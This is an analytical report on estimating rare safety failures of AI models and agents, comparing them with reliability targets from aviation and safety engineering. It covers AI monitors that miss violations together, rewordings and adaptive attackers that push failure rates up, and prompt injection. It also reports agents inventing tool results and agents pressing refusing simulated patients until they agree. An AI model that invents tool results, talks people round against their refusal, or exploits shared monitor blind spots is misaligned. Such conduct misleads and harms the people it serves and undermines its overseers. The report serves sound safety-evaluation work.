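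The prompts are also far from ordinary. Eshra and colleagues use a small open model to turn random numbers into strings of tokens. A safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts they sent to Claude. Changing the small model changes the prompts and can greatly change the estimate. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B wrote overlong answers to 54.5% of one kind of prompt and 0.9% of another. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating rates in real use. They checked the method's accuracy only where failures were common enough to measure by plain sampling.

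Research on still rarer events has used very simple cases. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates the probability that a model with one to four layers picks a particular next token, when that probability is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs that trigger the event often found none and estimated the probability as zero. An older method based on the model's internal activity tended to overestimate. The paper's own method was usually more accurate, but the older one could score better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, as a safety auditor might.

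### Different users and deliberate attackers

All these estimates apply only to the kinds of prompts in the test. Suppose three million clean trials have shown that a model's failure rate is below one in a million. If 0.1% of real conversations are of a kind missing from the test, and the model fails in 1% of those, its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, ten times the supposed limit.

For fairly common failures, changes in how people use a model may affect forecasts less than one would fear. Williams and colleagues estimate that if their simulation had reproduced OpenAI's software perfectly, changes in what people asked would have made their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 wrong by a factor of only about 2.5. But they warn that this result might not hold after a large change in what a model can do. A new tool, for example, could lead to conversations that older logs don't contain.

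Small differences in wording can matter far more. In the rewording test by Angell and colleagues, rewording a request could change the probability of failure by several orders of magnitude, and plain sampling confirmed the pattern. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 100 requests 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests as originally worded and to 61% with the worst rewording of each.

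Attackers deliberately search for such wordings, but Jones and colleagues leave adaptive attackers out of their forecasts, and none of the other methods accounts for them. Opus 5's failure rate was 34 times as high against the stronger of Gray Swan's two attackers as against the weaker one, so a statistically sound forecast based on the weaker attacker could still have been far too low.

### A grader with one false alarm per thousand

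At these volumes, another model has to grade most of the answers. Let *θ* be the true failure rate, *r* the share of real failures that the grader catches, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Dobi and colleagues give the measured rate as

measured rate = *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*)

When failures are rare, the second term dominates, because missing 10% of real failures lowers the measured rate by at most 10%, while even a tiny *f* can be many times larger than *θ*.

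Suppose a grader catches every real failure and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers. An older model's true failure rate is 0.001%, and a newer model's is ten times lower. The tester samples 10 million answers from each.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| Real failures | 100 | 10 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Measured failure rate | 0.1010% | 0.1001% |

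A tenfold improvement would reduce the total number of alarms by less than 1%. The number of false alarms varies by about 100 between samples by chance, so the tester couldn't distinguish the two models. The tester also couldn't use the 3/*n* rule, which requires zero observed failures, because three million harmless answers would produce about 3,000 false alarms.

Solving the equation for the true rate gives (measured rate − *f*)/(*r* − *f*), but using this formula requires knowing *f* very precisely. If the tester believes that *f* is 0.099% when it is really 0.1%, the older model's estimated failure rate doubles. People would have to check about 10 million harmless answers even to measure *f* with a standard error of 0.001 percentage points.

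Having people check only the flagged answers takes much less work than having them check every answer. In the example, they would read about 10,100 answers per model to find the real failures. This removes false alarms but can't recover failures the grader missed, and real graders miss many. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compares a grader with human labels on 5,000 decisions, of which 146 concerned harmful content. The grader caught only 48% of the harmful cases and wrongly flagged 233 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. Most of the harmful cases it missed presented the content as educational or explanatory.

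A grader's error rate can also change with the model or attack being tested. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit using 6,442 human-labeled answers, found that automatic graders did only slightly better than chance on average in adversarial tests. An attack can appear more successful than it is because the grader mislabels harmless answers as harmful. If a new model discusses the danger at length when it refuses, a grader might wrongly flag more of its refusals, making the model look worse than its predecessor.

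### Can anyone measure the trend?

Nobody seems to have published a trend for rare failures of frontier models. OpenAI tracks only the more common failures in its chat traffic. Published estimates for rarer failures come mainly from studies of small open models, older Claude models, mathematics problems and overlong answers. None of these studies tracks a safety behavior across several generations of frontier models using the same prompts and grader.

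Developers are better placed than outsiders to estimate rare failures, because they have the model weights that importance sampling requires and the logs of real use. They could keep a fixed set of harmful requests, each worded in many ways, and re-estimate the failure probabilities for every new model, with people checking the flagged answers. That would show whether newer models failed less often on those requests, but it wouldn't give the failure rate for real use or for new attacks.

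Agents would be harder to measure. The correction *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) is a product of one factor for every token on which the copy and the original differ, so it tends to vary more as answers get longer, and a few samples can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues outline how to extend their method to reasoning models and multi-turn conversations, but they haven't tested either extension. No direct measurement yet shows whether frontier models' rarest failures are declining faster or more slowly than their task failures.

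## What high-stakes uses require

A safety behavior can improve quickly and still be too unreliable for some uses. Engineers who design aircraft or nuclear plants first decide how often a dangerous failure may happen, then check whether a system meets that limit. Most published failure rates for AI models are per reply or per run, while many engineering targets are per hour, so comparing them requires converting units.

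### Targets in safety engineering

In civil aviation, a catastrophic failure may occur no more than once per billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this figure from a goal for the whole aircraft of less than one accident caused by its systems per 10 million hours. If 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident, each must be limited to a hundredth of that rate. Even then, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, counting only one of each aircraft's many critical systems.

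The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets lower allowed probabilities for more severe failures, and also requires that no single failure be catastrophic. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) makes an exception for emergency evacuation equipment, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate a probability. The FAA instead requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations. AI agents pose a similar problem, since people can ask them for almost anything.

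The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general and defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level has one scale for functions needed at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions in frequent or continuous use.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
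| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

(Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 requirement as below 1 in 100,000, but that is the strict end of the band, not its limit.)

Dividing an hourly failure target by the number of actions per hour gives the target per action. At one failure per billion hours, an agent that takes one consequential action a day can fail at most once in about 42 million actions, and one that takes a million a day at most once in about 42 trillion. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) make the same conversion for a flight-control program that processes ten inputs a second. To keep its chance of failing on a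 ten-hour flight to one in a billion, the program can fail on at most about three inputs in 10¹⁵.

### How far testing can go

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, showed that nobody could confirm such a rate by testing. The flight-control program would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing, so a tester with one copy would wait more than a million years for a failure, and a tester with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics. If an observer with no prior opinion watches a program run for *t* hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for at least another *t* hours without one is 50%. The program would therefore have to pass a billion hours of testing without a failure before the observer could give it a 50% chance of lasting a billion more.

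A steep early fall in a model's failure rate is weak evidence that the rate will reach a very low target, because testing tends to find the frequent faults first, and removing the rare ones that remain improves reliability less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program that failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug and on 0.08% after they had removed six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight-control target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years. In data from a command-and-control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

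The argument about testing time is weaker for some AI agents than for flight software. Butler and Finelli write that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant system, but an AI company can run thousands of copies of an agent at once. They also concede that testers could verify a very low failure rate for a system that gets few inputs, if each test is quick. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the agent with one consequential action a day meets the aviation target would take about 125 million trials without a failure, which would be expensive but conceivable.

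The harder conditions to meet are that the trials resemble real use, the grader makes almost no errors, and the agent stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program less reliable by any amount, so a long clean record from before the fix does not guarantee reliability afterwards. Replacing an agent's model changes far more than one fix does, and developers release new models every few months.

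Regulators and standards bodies have responded in different ways to the difficulty of demonstrating very high reliability. An aviation standard quoted by Littlewood and Strigini sets no numerical target for software errors because no available method could confirm one with enough confidence. It instead gives guidelines for good development practice, but Littlewood and Strigini consider these far short of the assurance needed. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, its highest safety integrity level, but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate reliability that high. British nuclear guidelines from 1991 told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety a plant needed had to come from separate mechanisms.

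### A million actions a day

Suppose a company's agent takes a million consequential actions a day, such as making payments, writing to customers and changing records. The agent studies discussed so far give violation rates per run, not per consequential action, so this example uses the rate at which GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, about 207 per 100,000 replies. At that rate, the agent would break a rule roughly 2,000 times a day. If 1% of those violations were severe, which is purely an assumption, the company would have about 20 severe violations a day, or one in 50,000 actions.

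The company adds a monitor, a second model that checks each action before it takes effect. In tests with planted violations, the monitor misses 5% of them. If its misses are independent of the agent's failures, it lets through one of the 20 severe violations each day.

However, the tests don't show that the misses are unrelated. The agent commits a severe violation on 0.002% of inputs, and the monitor would miss a violation on 5% of inputs. All of the agent's severe violations could fall within that 5%, in which case the monitor would stop none of the 20.

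The truth probably lies between these extremes, because some inputs confuse both models. Suppose 1% of inputs do, 18 of the 20 severe violations occur on them, and the monitor misses half of the violations there. If it misses about 4.5% on the other inputs, its overall miss rate on the test is still 5%, but it lets through nine severe violations a day.

A second monitor with the same miss rates might help a lot or not at all. The middle row of the table assumes that the two monitors miss hard inputs independently of each other.

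| Agent's and monitors' failures | Severe violations with one monitor | With two monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 a day | 1 every 20 days |
| More common on the same hard inputs | 9 a day | 4.5 a day |
| On exactly the same inputs | 20 a day | 20 a day |

A company that multiplies its layers' miss rates together is assuming the first row.

Suppose the company will accept one severe violation a year. The agent's own violation rate would have to fall 7,300-fold, to one in 365 million actions. If it halved every seven months, as the rate at which ChatGPT helped with crime roughly did between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, this would take about seven and a half years. Adding one monitor would cut that to five years if its misses were unrelated to the agent's failures, but only to nearly seven if both tended to fail on the same hard inputs. Even this pace may be optimistic, because the borrowed rate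 comes from invented tool results, which became more common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Confirming that the agent had met the target would take about 1.1 billion actions without a severe violation, or three years of the agent's work.

### Why layers fail together

Conventional software has the same problem. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. In Butler and Finelli's example, three versions run once a second and each fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the voting system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, its chance of failing in a given hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

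Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separate versions of a program fail independently by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than they would have if the assumption were true. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to programmers making similar mistakes and to some inputs being intrinsically harder than others. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably hard, so another version is more likely to fail on it too.

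A short test can't rule out correlated failures. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. Two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent. Even if the true rate were once in 10 million hours, a tester who ran the system for 100 years would most likely see no joint failure.

AI models also seem to share weaknesses. The requests on which Hughes and colleagues' attack worked least well were largely the same across models, and the monitors Anthropic tested accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can accept the same bad argument the agent did. A payment limit enforced in ordinary software doesn't depend on the argument, so it is less likely to fail when the agent does.

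### Fixed thresholds before autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organizations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a sandboxed pilot to real work, much as regulators certify an aircraft before it enters service. They want stricter requirements for agents that act without human review, but don't suggest specific scores in either case.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar idea into a document, called a profile, for each deployed agent. The September 2026 draft comes from a group that includes MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, and a former acting head of the US national bank regulator. A profile states how autonomous the agent is, where it works, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. It also sets "floors", conditions the agent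 must pass regardless of its average performance. For an example agent that sorts alerts about possible financial crime, one floor is that it must not invent facts in the written accounts it drafts.

The profile has three levels of assurance. The institution only describes the agent at the lowest level and tests it at the middle level. A qualified outsider runs the tests at the highest level. The example profiles are valid for a month, or until a material change to the model, tools or controls. The proposal is not a regulatory requirement, but it addresses a gap, because US bank regulators' April 2026 guidance on model risk excludes agents.

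The main weakness of any threshold is the test used to check it. An agent that passes a threshold by taking no prohibited action in 1,000 trials could still have a true rate of about 3 in 1,000. If each trial stands for one action, the agent in the example would take 3,000 prohibited actions a day at that rate. Hsu and colleagues leave open how many times testers should repeat a test. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could optimize for the scores without fixing the underlying failures, and that companies could use good scores to justify releasing an agent too early.

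Thresholds are better at ruling agents out than at proving them safe. An agent that breaks a rule in 6% of runs, as GPT-5.5 did on τ-bench, will very probably fail a test of 100 runs that allows no violations. An agent that breaks a rule in one run out of 100,000 will almost certainly pass the same test, even if its job requires a lower rate.

### Comparison with human error

A different standard is whether the agent does better than the people who do the work now. Littlewood and Strigini use robotic surgery as an example. Human surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients, and it might also operate where a surgeon can't. Requiring no more than one failure per billion hours would keep such a robot out of use and leave patients at greater risk.

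The comparison requires a measured human error rate, which researchers often don't have. *χ-Bench* (also spelled CHI-Bench; Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on healthcare administration in a simulated office with 20 applications and a 1,290-document handbook. An agent may have to ask an insurer to approve a treatment, review such a request on the insurer's behalf, or contact a patient and write a care plan. After handing a case on, the agent can't undo that step.

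The researchers tested 30 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts at each of 75 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, did best, passing 28.0% of single attempts and all three attempts on 18.7% of tasks. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the figures were 20.9% and 9.3%. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since. The table gives the results for Opus 4.6, with 25 tasks in each row.

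| Work | Single attempts passed | Tasks passed at least once in three | Tasks passed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting approval | 18.7% | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| Reviewing requests | 41.3% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| Care management | 24.0% | 48.0% | 4.0% |

When reviewing requests, Opus 4.6 passed ten tasks every time, failed 14 every time and had mixed results on only one. An insurer that could recognize the ten in advance could delegate them and leave the rest to its staff. In care management, the agent passed one task every time and 11 only sometimes, so a past success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. But CHI-Bench has no strong human baseline yet, so we can't tell from these figures whether the agent is worse than the staff.

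An agent can pose different risks from the people it replaces, even if its error rate is the same. Suppose each of 1,000 clerks has an independent 1% chance of misreading a new form. About ten will get it wrong, and colleagues may notice the disagreement. Now suppose 1,000 copies of one model handle the form, with a 1% chance that they all misread it the same way and a 99% chance that none do. The expected number of errors is ten in both cases, but an insurer or a regulator would probably fear the second case more.

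### Limits on what the agent can do

Others focus less on the model's failure rate and more on limiting the damage a failure can do. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing a system's surroundings so that its software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. Hsu and colleagues divide an agent's actions into 12 classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo. The classes range from reading a file to moving money, changing access rights and creating further agents. They write that, judged by actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

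Such limits can make human review affordable. At 30 seconds per action, checking a million actions a day would take more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. If all 20 severe violations fall among the 1% of actions that nobody can undo, the company needs only about ten reviewers to check those 10,000 actions a day. If they catch 90% of the severe violations, two a day get through.

Each reviewer would approve almost 1,000 actions a day and see about two dangerous ones. Research on automation finds that people who supervise a system that is usually right become slow and inattentive. Hsu and colleagues therefore want evidence that reviewers are actually checking proposals, such as how long they take and how often they edit or reject one. Testers can also insert harmless but wrong proposals and count how many the reviewers catch. If the logs show reflexive approval, the profile classifies the agent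 as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

Permissions also can't prevent harm from actions that the job requires. In CHI-Bench's care management tasks, some agents kept rewording and expanding an offer until a simulated patient who had refused agreed. CHI-Bench reports 337 of these failures, about 15% of all care management attempts. A care manager has to talk to patients, so that permission can't be removed. Several agents may also carry out a harmful action together even if each one's permissions are harmless alone, for example when one retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it.

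The failure rate a company can accept therefore depends on the limits it sets, and vice versa. A hard cap on payments can protect a company against a large loss even if it knows little about the model. But if a model talks with patients, the company has to know how the model behaves.

### Drafting, unattended work and attackers

Average task success is a reasonable first measure for a drafting assistant because a person reads the draft before using it, and an error mostly wastes that person's time. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because programmers check their output. The most important safety behavior here is honesty about the work, since a reader who is falsely told that all tests passed may skip the check.

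No one reviews an unattended agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when running unattended. Before ending review, a company needs to know which tasks the agent passes every time, how many severe violations to expect across the full workload, and what happens when the agent gets stuck. Hsu and colleagues argue that an agent that reliably stops in a safe state may be safer than one that hands control to an inattentive person. It is sensible to start with reversible tasks, because the company can learn the real failure rate while it can still correct the mistakes.

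If the system faces attackers, its failure rate in ordinary use is a poor measure of the risk. Suppose each attempt at a forbidden request has an independent 0.1% chance of success. With a limit of ten attempts per account, an attacker with one account has about a 1% chance of succeeding, but an attacker with 1,000 accounts gets 10,000 attempts and is almost certain to succeed. Limits per account are even less effective against prompt injection, because one attacker can reach many users' agents.

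The owner of such a system should assume that some attack will work and decide in advance what the agent will be able to do afterward. If an agent reads email from strangers but has no access to payments, no instruction hidden in an email can make it send money. One drawback is that someone else then has to make the payments.
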